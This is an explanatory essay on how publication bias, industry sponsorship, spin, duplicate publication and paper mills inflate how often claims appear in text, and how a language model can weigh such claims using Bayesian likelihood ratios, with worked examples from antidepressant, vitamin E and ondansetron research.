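# How language models should weigh claims whose frequency reflects publication incentives rather than truth

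## Why a common claim is not always a well-supported one

A language model draws most of its knowledge from published writing. A claim's corpus prevalence is how often it appears in a body of text relative to the claims that contradict it. Prevalence tends to rise with the evidence, because people write more about what they have found to be true. But it can also rise because a company pays for studies of its own product, or because striking results are easier to publish than dull ones. A model that treats prevalence as support will carry those distortions into its answers. Deciding how much weight a common claim deserves is partly a statistical problem and partly a matter of how developers train models and supply them with documents.

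### Mentions, tests and truth

Suppose researchers have praised a sleep supplement in twelve papers, and someone asks a language model whether it works. Four of the papers report the same clinical trial, six are reviews that cite it, and two describe small trials by other teams. The claim therefore appears in twelve papers but rests on only three independent trials. Neither number settles whether the supplement works, because all three trials could be misleading, and even an untested remedy may help people sleep.

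Real literatures show the same gap between mentions and tests. In *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997) searched for every published randomized trial of ondansetron, a drug against nausea and vomiting after surgery. They found 84 apparent trials, with 11,980 patients on the drug, but only 70 trials and 8,645 patients remained once they accounted for nine trials that had appeared in 23 separate reports. Readers had little chance of noticing the duplication, because only one of the 23 reports mentioned, in a footnote, that a fuller version would follow, and four pairs of reports on identical trials had no authors in common.

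The duplicates also made the benefit look larger, because the trials with the best results were the ones that reappeared. For the most heavily duplicated comparison, a 4 mg injection against a placebo, doctors had to treat 6.4 patients to spare one from vomiting, based on the 19 original reports. Adding six duplicates lowered the figure to 4.9, which overstated the drug's effect by 23%.

Systematic reviews gather all the research on a question. In *Collecting data*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for such reviews, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) tell reviewers to count studies rather than reports. This takes what they call "detective work", in which reviewers compare registration numbers, sponsors, hospitals and dates, and sometimes have to write to the researchers.

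Even a correct count of tests can mislead. In 1993 two large observational studies, which compared people who took vitamin E with people who did not, associated the vitamin with roughly 40% fewer heart attacks and similar events. Both studies had the same weakness, because people who choose to take vitamins may differ from others in many ways that protect the heart. In 2000 a large randomized trial, HOPE, found no benefit. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) examined how later articles treated the two 1993 studies. Half of the 2005 articles that cited them still favoured vitamin E, and about a third were unfavourable.

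That sample probably leans towards defenders of the vitamin, as Tatsioni and colleagues point out, because a writer who has given up on a claim has less reason to cite it. But even among 2005 articles that cited HOPE, only 41% were unfavourable. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on preventive care, now recommends against vitamin E for preventing heart disease or cancer. Its *Vitamin, Mineral, and Multivitamin Supplementation to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Cancer* (2022) cites nine randomized trials with 107,772 participants, which together showed no effect on deaths. Anyone who had counted the 2005 articles citing the original studies would have concluded in favour of the vitamin.

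### How written claims reach a model's answer

The longest stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, in a stretch of text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six openly released models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, four of which were trained on 22 trillion tokens each. The sources include Wikipedia, abstracts and full papers from the medical archive PubMed, and several large crawls of the web. The twelve supplement papers could enter such a collection directly, along with any news stories and shop pages that repeat them. Each appearance of the claim would adjust the weights slightly in its favor, even if nobody had decided that repetition should count.

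Developers do remove some repetition. The K2-Horizon team deleted duplicate documents across its whole collection and kept the copy from the source it ranked higher. This removes copies of a document, but it would probably miss differently worded reports of one trial, such as the ondansetron duplicates, which appeared under different authors and in one case in two languages.

Newer methods can also add repetition. About 10 trillion of the tokens in the K2-Horizon training data are synthetic, or written by other models, and the team based part of this text on documents from its own web collection. If those documents mostly support a claim, the synthetic text may well support it too. The claim then appears more often without having been tested any further. This can happen without anyone intending it, and *K2-Horizon* does not measure how often it does.

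After pretraining, developers finetune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes a common form of finetuning in which the examples are selected conversations where an assistant answers a user well. Developers often then adjust the model towards answers that a scoring system rates highly. Finetuning can change how a model handles a doubtful claim, for instance by teaching it to express uncertainty, but it builds on what the model learned in pretraining. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, and its supervised finetuning used 330 billion, about 2% as many.

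A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it has no access to anything published later. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a search component takes the user's question, finds relevant passages in a collection that people can keep up to date, and places them in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers (Tang, Li and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, 2026). Older systems searched once, but in newer ones the model chooses what to look for and when to stop. Research agents of this kind often run more than 20 rounds of searches on one task, according to *AgentIR* (2026). All twelve supplement papers could easily end up in a single prompt.

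The frequency of a claim can affect a model's answer through the weights, which are set in training, and through the mix of documents in the prompt. The effect is easier to correct in the prompt. A developer who sees that ten of twelve passages trace back to one trial can remove nine of them, but has no comparable way to remove nine mentions from the weights.

The two can also reinforce each other. Some retrieval systems have the model write a hypothetical answer and then search for documents that resemble it. Tang and colleagues warn that the search will match this invented text even if the collection doesn't support it. A model whose training text was full of praise for the supplement might draft a favourable answer and so retrieve favourable papers. That last step is an inference; their survey does not report a test of it.

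### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives a rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the evidence's likelihood ratio. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

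Suppose the supplement starts at odds of 1 to 4, and a trial then finds that it works. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, model how a scientific community comes to accept a claim, and one of their settings has conventional error rates: a study finds a real effect 80% of the time and reports an effect that does not exist 5% of the time. A positive result is then 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 times as probable if the supplement works. The calculation takes one line:

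prior odds 1/4 × likelihood ratio 16 = posterior odds 4

Odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of 80%, so one decent trial has moved the claim from unlikely to likely.

Suppose a review then cites the same trial and adds no evidence of its own. To someone who already knows the trial's result, the review is about equally likely whether or not the supplement works, because the reviewer relied only on the trial. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the odds should stay at 4 to 1. A reader who mistook the review for a second trial would multiply the odds by 16 again and get 64 to 1, or 98%.

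A null result, in which a study does not detect the effect it looked for, lowers the probability that the supplement works. With the same error rates, its likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21. After one positive trial and one null trial, the probability is 46%, but a reader who never hears of the null trial would still put it at 80%.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The probabilities a model states show whether it gives evidence the right weight. A model is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. For example, about 80% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 80% are true. Checking calibration takes many claims, because a single outcome can hardly show that 80% was wrong.

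The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower is better. Suppose a model assigns 80% to each of two claims, one true and one false. The squared gaps are 0.04 and 0.64, so the score is 0.34. If the model had assigned 50% to both, it would have scored 0.25, because raising the probability from 50% to 80% helps less on the true claim than it hurts on the false one.

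A model can be well calibrated without distinguishing true claims from false ones. If half the claims in a test are true, a model that gives every claim a 50% probability is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score also rewards a model for making this distinction, so researchers often report it alongside calibration.

These measures can show when a model is overconfident in claims because they are common. If a model assigned 95% to every claim that dominates its training text, but only 70% of those claims were true, its Brier score on them would be about 0.27, compared with 0.21 if it had assigned 70% to each. A test that only counted correct answers might not reveal the overconfidence, because the model would still be right more often than not.

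### Why frequency is usually a good guide

Prevalence is still some evidence of truth. People who observe the same world independently tend to agree on what is true and to make different mistakes. If two independent observers each get a question right 70% of the time and otherwise land at random on one of ten wrong answers, they agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on the same wrong answer less than 1% of the time. When they agree, they are right in about 98% of cases. Much of the text that models learn from is similar, with thousands of people recording the same dates and boiling points for their own purposes. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models tend to prefer correct answers even when that text also contains contradictory answers to the same questions.

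A rule of distrusting popular claims would therefore do great damage. Nissen and colleagues limit their own warnings to small facts that a field accepts after one or two dozen studies. They exempt claims such as the one that smoking causes cancer. So much has been written about that claim because it has been researched so heavily, and it has held up against well-funded opponents who had every reason to find fault with it. A model ought to be very confident that smoking causes cancer, partly because the claim is so common.

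The two observers needed to be independent. The K2-Horizon team leaves most of its synthetic text unchecked on a related assumption, that an occasional slip such as 2 + 2 = 5 is ordinary noise in a document whose other tokens are fine. This is reasonable when errors are scattered, but not when they share a cause, because they then produce the same wrong answer and look just like independent agreement. If journals reject trials that found no effect from the supplement, the trials that mistakenly found one are published and seem to support one another. Twelve favourable papers could come from a supplement that works, or from one that failed in a dozen unpublished trials. To distinguish these cases, a model that has only the papers needs information about how they came to be written.

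## How publication, funding and repetition change what is written

How much anyone can trust the supplement's twelve favourable papers depends on what happens to studies before they are published. From choosing the question to writing the newspaper story, people make decisions that can depend on what a study found or who paid for it. Some of these decisions keep unfavourable findings out of the literature and others make favourable ones appear more often, and both raise the favourable claim's corpus prevalence.

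### The choice of question

Funding can shape a literature before anyone has a result, because a company has good reason to prefer research questions whose answers are unlikely to hurt its sales. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a review of companies' role in medical research, describes how Fabbri and colleagues sorted projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and only 10% at highly processed food. All the exercise studies could be honest and correct, but anyone who ranked the causes of obesity by how much these projects had published on them would put lack of exercise well above highly processed food.

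The same review also cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can correctly show that the drug works without testing whether a rival's drug works better.

Researchers with nothing to sell can also publish misleadingly favorable comparisons. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) reports a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat conventional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline, meaning that they compared the new method with a poor version of the old one.

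### Flexible analysis

After collecting the data, researchers still have to decide which outcome counts as success, whom to leave out, and how to handle people who dropped out. If they decide after looking at the results, they have many chances to find a false positive. A trial of a useless drug with ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has about a 40% chance of producing at least one. The researchers can then build their article around that outcome.

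In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) compared journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the FDA, neither of two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine had shown a significant benefit. The researchers who published the trials pooled them and switched to a secondary method of handling dropouts, and the combined result became significant. When Turner and colleagues pooled the trials using the original method, the benefit was small and not statistically significant. The article did report the two separate nonsignificant results, starting on the fifth page of its results section.

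In published machine learning studies that use brain scans to detect Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia, reported accuracy falls as the samples grow, although a diagnostic system should become more accurate, or at least no worse, as it learns from more patients. In *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) attribute this to two causes. First, teams repeatedly adjust their systems against the same test data until the systems fit the peculiarities of that data. Second, small samples produce widely varying accuracy figures, and the higher ones are more likely to be published.

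Flexible analysis can skew a count of studies more than failure to publish does. Suppose five studies support a claim and five contradict it. Leaving one of the contradicting studies unpublished raises the supporting share from 50% to 56%, but analyzing it in a way that makes it support the claim raises the share to 60%.

### The file drawer

Publication bias is the tendency for a study's result to affect whether the study is published. The file drawer effect is the part of this bias that arises when researchers don't write up or submit null results. It is hard to measure because a study that nobody wrote up usually leaves no trace.

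*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) examines experiments run through TESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. TESS runs survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and keeps a list of all of them. Its reviewers have rejected more than three quarters of proposals in recent years and require enough participants to detect the expected effect, so a null result is unlikely to be due to poor design.

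Franco and colleagues traced 221 of these experiments, from 2002 to 2012. About 60% of those with strong results were published, compared with half of those with mixed results and only 20% of those with null results. Most of the gap arose before any editor was involved, because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. They wrote up strong results about 60 percentage points more often. On these figures, roughly 57% of written-up null results were published, compared with 63% of written-up strong results. Franco and colleagues found no significant link between result and publication among the written-up experiments.

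They also had emails from 26 researchers who explained why they had not written a paper about a null result. Fifteen believed that such a paper had no chance of publication, even if they found the result interesting. Nine had prioritized other projects. The remaining two had left null results from good samples unpublished, then published papers supporting their original hypotheses using smaller, worse samples of people who were easy to recruit.

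### What journals accept

The fifteen pessimists were guessing what editors wanted, so a journal's preferences can affect the literature even if its editors never reject a null result. Registered reports remove the guesswork because reviewers assess the question and methods, and the journal decides whether to publish, before anyone knows the results.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

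Psychologists can't reach a 96% rate of positive results just by choosing their hypotheses well, because at the conventional 80% detection rate, even a field in which every hypothesis was true would get positive results in only 80% of studies. But the gap between 96% and the 44% found in registered reports can't all be attributed to editors' bias. Registered reports also leave less room for flexible analysis and give researchers less reason to abandon a null result, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt. Scheel and colleagues treat a reduction in these biases as a plausible factor, but not the whole explanation.

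Journals can also affect where a finding appears. *Observational studies of antidepressant use and suicide risk* (2023) found that studies linking antidepressants to a higher risk of suicide were less likely to appear in psychiatric journals. If they appeared in other journals, the total number of these studies would not change, but a model that searched only psychiatric journals would retrieve fewer of them.

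Some journals also have a financial interest, because companies buy reprints to use in marketing. Merck paid the *New England Journal of Medicine* $836,000 for reprints of a single trial of its painkiller Vioxx. *Relationships among commercial practices and author conflicts of interest in biomedical publishing* (Graham, Majdik and colleagues, 2020) examined 128,781 articles in 159 journals. In journals that accepted reprint fees, the odds that an article's authors had declared a financial conflict of interest were 2.8 times as high. Advertising, which people worry about more, made no clear difference. The study counted conflicts rather than results, so it shows where authors with ties to companies publish, but not whether editors prefer their conclusions.

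### Antidepressants, from the regulator's files to the journals

Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application for approval. They name the main outcome in advance and later hand over the results. The FDA's files therefore include trials that were never published in a journal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used these files to check the literature on 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

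The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 11 were published in articles that conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published in articles that agreed with the FDA's judgment. Someone who read every published article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged only 51% positive. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

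In the FDA's data, antidepressants beat placebo by an average of 0.31 standard deviations on measures of depression. In the journals, the average benefit was 0.41 standard deviations, which is 32% larger. A model that learned from the journals would be correct that antidepressants work but would overstate their benefit.

de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, added 31 trials of newer drugs and followed all 105 further, into the wording of abstracts and the citations that each trial received.

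| Stage | Positive | Not positive |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA's judgment | 53 | 52 |
| Trials that reached print, by the FDA's judgment | 52 | 25 |
| The same trials, by the result the article presented | 62 | 15 |
| The same trials, by the message the reader took away | 73 positive or softened | 4 plainly negative |

Ten trials went from negative to positive between the second and third rows because the researchers omitted unfavourable outcomes or replaced the planned main outcome with a more favourable one. Nobody could have discovered this from the articles alone.

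The last row is mostly due to spin, which is reporting that makes a result look more favourable than the data warrant. Five abstracts concluded that the drug worked although the main result was not significant, and five more hinted at the same conclusion. One article on fluoxetine (Prozac) reported a p-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, but its authors still concluded that the drug's effect was significantly more marked than that of the placebo. Spin changes how people or models will classify studies without changing the number of studies. It probably matters most when they see only the abstract, because they then have little chance of noticing that the main result doesn't support the conclusion.

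Psychotherapy research has a similar gap. A meta-analysis had classed 35% of a set of 142 papers as negative, but de Vries and colleagues found that only 8% of the abstracts concluded that the therapy was no better than the control condition. They could not establish which outcomes the researchers had planned to emphasise, so they do not claim that any particular abstract contains spin.

### Citations and news stories

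After trials are published, other writers may cite the positive ones more often. By January 2016, the positive antidepressant trials had been cited an average of 92 times each, and the negative ones 32 times. For psychotherapy trials, the averages were 111 and 58. A rough calculation from the antidepressant averages suggests that about nine in ten citations to the published trials went to trials that readers would have taken as positive, although the FDA judged only half of all the trials positive.

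Writers may not have avoided negative results deliberately, since positive trials also appeared in journals with higher impact factors, which more people read. Either way, each citation of a positive trial repeats the claim that the treatment works, and a model's training text can include that citation even if it does not include the trial.

News coverage multiplies claims much faster. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. The press had mentioned these articles in 15,708 news stories, an average of 53 per article. They had also appeared in 745 policy documents and 418 times on Wikipedia. Articles whose authors had recent ties to a large technology company received about twice as much attention as the rest from both other researchers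 and the public. Publicity campaigns could explain the difference, but so could companies having better data or working with researchers who were already prominent.

### Studies that companies pay for

The sponsorship effect is the tendency of studies to favour the interests of whoever paid for them. The broadest evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues. It draws on 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

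Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of the independent studies of a drug found that it worked, the first ratio would imply that about 64% of the company-funded ones did. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, too few to say much.

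Lundh and colleagues found that company-funded studies were no worse than others on the usual measures of quality. They found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, how well they followed them up, or how selectively they reported outcomes. Company-funded studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. However, their conclusions agreed with their own results less often.

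A reader who graded each study with a standard quality checklist would miss much of the sponsorship effect. A study whose comparison favours the sponsor's drug, for instance, would easily pass. Part of the effect could be innocent, since a company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug that did badly in small ones. Lundh and colleagues nevertheless concluded that there is an industry bias that standard assessments do not explain.

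The effect may be larger in nutrition. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times as high when the manufacturer had paid for the study. Odds ratios run higher than the risk ratios that Cochrane used, so the two are not directly comparable. None of the 16 intervention studies with only industry funding had an unfavourable outcome, compared with 7 of the 19 others.

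Publication bias also occurs in research without a profit motive. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* (Driessen, Hollon and colleagues, 2015) examined trials of psychotherapy for depression funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Of the 55 trials that began, 13 never led to a publication, so Driessen and colleagues asked the researchers for the missing data. Compared with control conditions, therapy had an average benefit of 0.52 standard deviations in the published studies and 0.20 in the unpublished ones. The combined average was 0.39, a quarter less than in the published studies alone.

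### Influence without fraud

Two mathematical models show that a company can bias a whole field even if every scientist in it is honest, though debates about sponsorship often turn into arguments about scientists' honesty.

Holman and Bruner (2017) open *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* with a disaster in cardiology. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats because they believed this would prevent heart attacks. Some researchers wanted to test whether patients lived longer, which would take years. Others measured only heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded this second group, who published a great deal, wrote textbooks and advised the FDA. Their method became the default even among researchers without company funding. In 1989, a large randomized trial found that the drugs increased the risk of death.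 Estimates of the deaths they caused range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner emphasise that the favoured researchers held their views before they received the money. To show that this is enough, they simulate a community of 20 scientists who want only the truth. The scientists compare a drug that succeeds 45% of the time with no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. Each scientist measures success slightly differently, and some of their methods make the drug look better than it is. In each round the scientists run trials, share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Occasionally one leaves, and a newcomer adopts the method of an existing scientist, usually a productive one.

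The company can act only by funding scientists whose methods already make its drug look good, which lets them run more trials. Their results then dominate the shared evidence, and they train more of the next generation of scientists. Even modest funding made the community considerably less likely to settle on the better option. The effect disappeared when everyone used the same method, because the company could no longer select scientists by method. Public funding can make this worse if it goes to the most productive scientists, since the company's money helped make them productive.

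*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a model inspired by the tobacco industry. In it, a company collects real, independent studies and passes on to policymakers only those that suit it. The company does not interfere with the scientists' work.

Small studies give a company much more to choose from, as an example with the same success rates shows. Suppose 100 independent teams each give the drug to 10 patients. It succeeds 45% of the time, but by luck about 26 of the teams will see it succeed in more than half of their patients. Those 26 studies together would show a success rate of about 65%. A scientist who read all 100 studies would get the right answer, but a policymaker who read mainly the company's selection would not. If one team had instead tested all 1,000 patients, the chance of seeing the drug succeed in more than half of them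 would have been below one in a thousand.

In simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, policymakers could end up with a false belief even though they updated rationally on all the evidence they received and the scientists had reached the truth. Journalists can accidentally have the same effect when they look for one study on each side, because this gives the misleading minority of studies half the space.

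Selective sharing and industrial selection would affect a model's training text differently. Selective sharing makes some studies appear more often than others, so counting every study exactly once would correct for it. This would not correct for industrial selection, because the company has changed which studies exist.

Neither model shows how common these practices are, but some recent evidence about social media research fits the first. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted how many years each author had received funding from, or worked with, each technology company. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total, and authors with six or more papers in the leading journals almost always had ties to a company. The data can't show whether companies pick prominent scientists or help make them prominent, and they don't show that anyone's findings were wrong. Ties were unusually common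 in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms behave, which seems more likely to embarrass their owners.

Readers could not see most of these ties. About 49% of the articles had an author with a tie recent enough for the journal's disclosure rules to apply, but only 20% contained any sign of one. Among the 227 articles whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. The true figures are probably higher, because when Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of journal editors, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them appeared in public records. A person or model that relies on disclosure statements to discount sponsored claims will miss many of them.

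### Paper mills

Paper mills are businesses that produce fake or worthless research articles and sell authorship to people who need publications for their careers. Lee reports an estimate by Richardson and colleagues (2025) that the number of suspected paper mill articles doubles every 1.5 years, about ten times as fast as the scientific literature as a whole. If both trends continued for six years, suspected articles would increase sixteenfold while the literature grew by about a third. Better detection could account for some of the growth in suspected articles, since only those that somebody has flagged are counted.

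A paper mill needs its articles about a supplement to pass review, whether or not the supplement works. The safest way to do that is presumably to imitate what journals already accept, which is mostly positive results on popular topics. If so, paper mills would make common claims even more common without adding any real data. Language models have also made manuscripts easier to write, for both honest researchers and paper mills.

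### Where the bias has shrunk

Medicine has made the most progress, largely by making trials harder to hide. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials publicly before they start, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for most drug trials.

The 2022 follow-up by Turner and colleagues covers 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals published all 15 positive trials as positive and 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%) as negative, compared with 11% of negative trials for the older drugs. The journals overstated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs, and Turner and colleagues found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs. De Vries and colleagues found the same change in their own collection, where all 25 trials that finished in 2004 or later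 had been published, including nine negative ones.

Registration probably caused much of the improvement, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Antidepressant makers also faced lawsuits and much bad publicity in those years, partly because of Turner's first study, and they might have changed without new rules. The newer trials were also about three times as large. Enforcement has been weak. By 2022 the US government had not collected more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law, and registered trials can still stay out of the journals for years.

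Other fields have changed less or had a different amount of bias to begin with. Turner and colleagues note that trials of drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety also showed reporting bias, though less than antidepressant trials did. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a 2010 review, found examples of such bias for 40 medical conditions. The US law doesn't apply to trials of psychotherapy. In psychology, registered reports were still rare enough in 2018 that Scheel and colleagues could find only 71.

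Research on language models has unusually close links to industry. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing and found that 28% had an author from a company, rising to more than a third in 2024. The field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. An affiliation is not evidence of bias, and nobody has yet compared the results of these papers with those of independent ones, as Cochrane did for drugs.

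Reform also changes the literature slowly because old articles stay in circulation. The journal articles that overstated the benefits of the 12 older antidepressants can still end up in training text, alongside the later papers that corrected them.

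## What a count of published results is worth as evidence

With conventional error rates, a positive trial is 16 times as probable if the supplement works as if it doesn't. That figure assumes that the reader would have seen the result whether it was positive or null. But whether a trial gets published depends partly on its result, so a positive result found in a journal is weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on the studies' error rates and on how much harder it is to publish null results.

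### One published positive result

Let 1 − b be a study's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and let a be its false positive rate. Suppose that all positive results reach print and that null results do so with probability s. A study of a true claim then becomes a published positive with probability 1 − b and a published null with probability b × s. The other studies disappear. Among the published studies of a true claim, the share with positive results is therefore (1 − b) / ((1 − b) + b × s). For a false claim, the same reasoning gives a / (a + (1 − a) × s). The likelihood ratio of a published positive is the first share divided by the second:

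[(1 − b) / ((1 − b) + b × s)] ÷ [a / (a + (1 − a) × s)]

Nissen and colleagues build their model of scientific acceptance on the same two shares. They point out that only the relative publication rate matters, so if 60% of positive results and 20% of null results were published, s would be one third.

The table uses 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. The last column shows the probability that the supplement works after one published positive trial, starting from a prior probability of 20%.

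| s | Likelihood ratio of a published positive | Likelihood ratio of a published null | Probability after one positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.21 | 80% |
| 1/3 | 6.8 | 0.089 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.037 | 41% |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.016 | 23% |
| 0 | 1 | none appear | 20% |

The survey experiments that Franco and colleagues traced are close to the second row, and the older antidepressants are close to the third. *The Search for Truth through Data* (2019), which similarly adds publication bias to Bayesian updating, includes the last row as an extreme case. If null results are never published, every published result is positive whether or not the claim is true, so another positive result is no evidence for the claim.

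Almost all of this loss comes from false claims. As s falls from 1 to 0.1, the positive share of published results rises from 80% to 98% for a true claim, but from 5% to 34% for a false one. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue that the strength of convincing generative AI output as evidence likewise depends mostly on how often it would appear if the claim were false. They recommend measuring this by running the whole procedure on cases where the effect is known to be absent.

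### Why a published null result counts for more

A published null result becomes stronger evidence against a claim as s, the share of null results that get published, falls. When every result is published, a null result divides the odds that the claim is true by about 5. At s = 0.1 it divides them by 27, and as s approaches zero the divisor approaches 76. If nine out of ten null results go unpublished, a published one suggests that there are others that were not.

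In a mixed literature, one positive result more than outweighs one null result when s = 1. When s = 0.1, three positive papers and one null paper have a combined ratio of about 0.84, which is slightly against the claim. The literature then supports the claim only if more than 76% of the published studies are positive, compared with 36% when there is no publication bias (s = 1).

Subtracting the number of null results from the number of positive ones can mislead even if every study is published. Nissen and colleagues consider tests that rarely produce false positives but often miss real effects. One null result is then mild evidence against a claim, while three positives and four nulls are strong evidence for it, although the difference is −1 in both cases. With a power of 30% and a false positive rate of 1%, the single null has a likelihood ratio of 0.71 and the seven studies have a combined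 ratio of about 6,700.

### Knowing how many studies there were

These ratios are for a reader who cannot infer from the number of published papers how many studies researchers ran. A reader with a trial registry can better estimate how many they ran. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) distinguishes readers who see only published results from those who also know, for instance from preregistrations, that other studies exist.

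Suppose the registry lists ten trials of the supplement, and three of them were published, all positive. Because all positive results are published in this model, the seven missing trials must have been null. Each published trial then has its full likelihood ratio of 16, and each missing one has a ratio of 0.21. The combined ratio is about 0.075, or 13 to 1 against the supplement. If the registry had listed only the three published trials, the ratio would have been 4,096 to 1 in favor. A reader without a registry who used s = 0.1 would get 23 to 1 in favor. The 2017 paper shows that a calculation based only on published results remains valid for someone who also has a registry, but it doesn't use the registry's information.

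Even without a registry, the number of papers can be evidence. At s = 0.1, a study of a true claim is published 82% of the time and a study of a false claim 14.5% of the time. If researchers would have run the same number of studies either way, a true claim would produce more than five times as many papers as a false one. But researchers also run more studies of products that someone hopes to sell, so a long list of papers may reflect only that interest. *Bayesian estimation of the number of unseen studies in a meta analysis* treats the number of missing studies as another unknown to estimate.

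Readers rarely know s either. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the supplement literature has no publication bias (s = 1) or a lot of it (s = 0.1). The value of three positive trials is then 35, much closer to the 23 they would have under heavy bias than to the 4,096 they would have under none. An unbroken run of positive results is much more probable under heavy bias, particularly if the claim is false, so it is evidence of bias as well as of the supplement's effect. A reader who only suspects heavy bias should therefore be nearly as cautious as one who is sure of it.

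### Adding flexible analysis

Flexible analysis raises the false positive rate above the 5% used so far. Seven independent attempts at a positive result would raise it to 30%, although real attempts overlap and would raise it more slowly.

With a = 0.3 and s = 0.1, a published positive has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and a published null has a ratio of 0.13. Suppose a reader finds ten positive papers and one null paper. The calculation is:

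1.2^10 × 0.13 ≈ 0.8

The exact likelihood ratio is 0.82, so a literature that favours the claim by ten to one is very weak evidence against it. Taking all eleven papers at face value would have given a ratio of about 230 billion. Correcting for missing null results but leaving the false positive rate at 5% would still have given about 1,200.

The result is sensitive to the false positive rate. If a were 0.1, the same eleven papers would favour the claim by about 25 to 1. But flexible analysis probably also helps researchers find real effects. If we account for this by raising the power to 90% while keeping a = 0.3, the combined ratio falls to 0.4, because the null result becomes less likely if the claim is true. Readers can seldom work out the right value of a from the articles, but they can check whether the researchers committed to an analysis in advance. A few positive studies with that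 commitment may be stronger evidence than dozens without it.

### How false claims become accepted as fact

Nissen and colleagues model a field whose members make none of these corrections. Researchers test a single claim repeatedly. After each published result, the community updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the correct error rates but assuming no publication bias. Testing stops when belief rises above an upper threshold, such as 99.9%, and the community accepts the claim as fact, or when belief falls below a matching lower threshold and the community rejects it.

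The community almost always accepts true claims. Whether it also accepts false ones depends mainly on how many null results are published. With 60% power, a 5% false positive rate and the 99.9% threshold, the community is likely to accept a false claim unless null results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. The community's initial opinion usually makes little difference.

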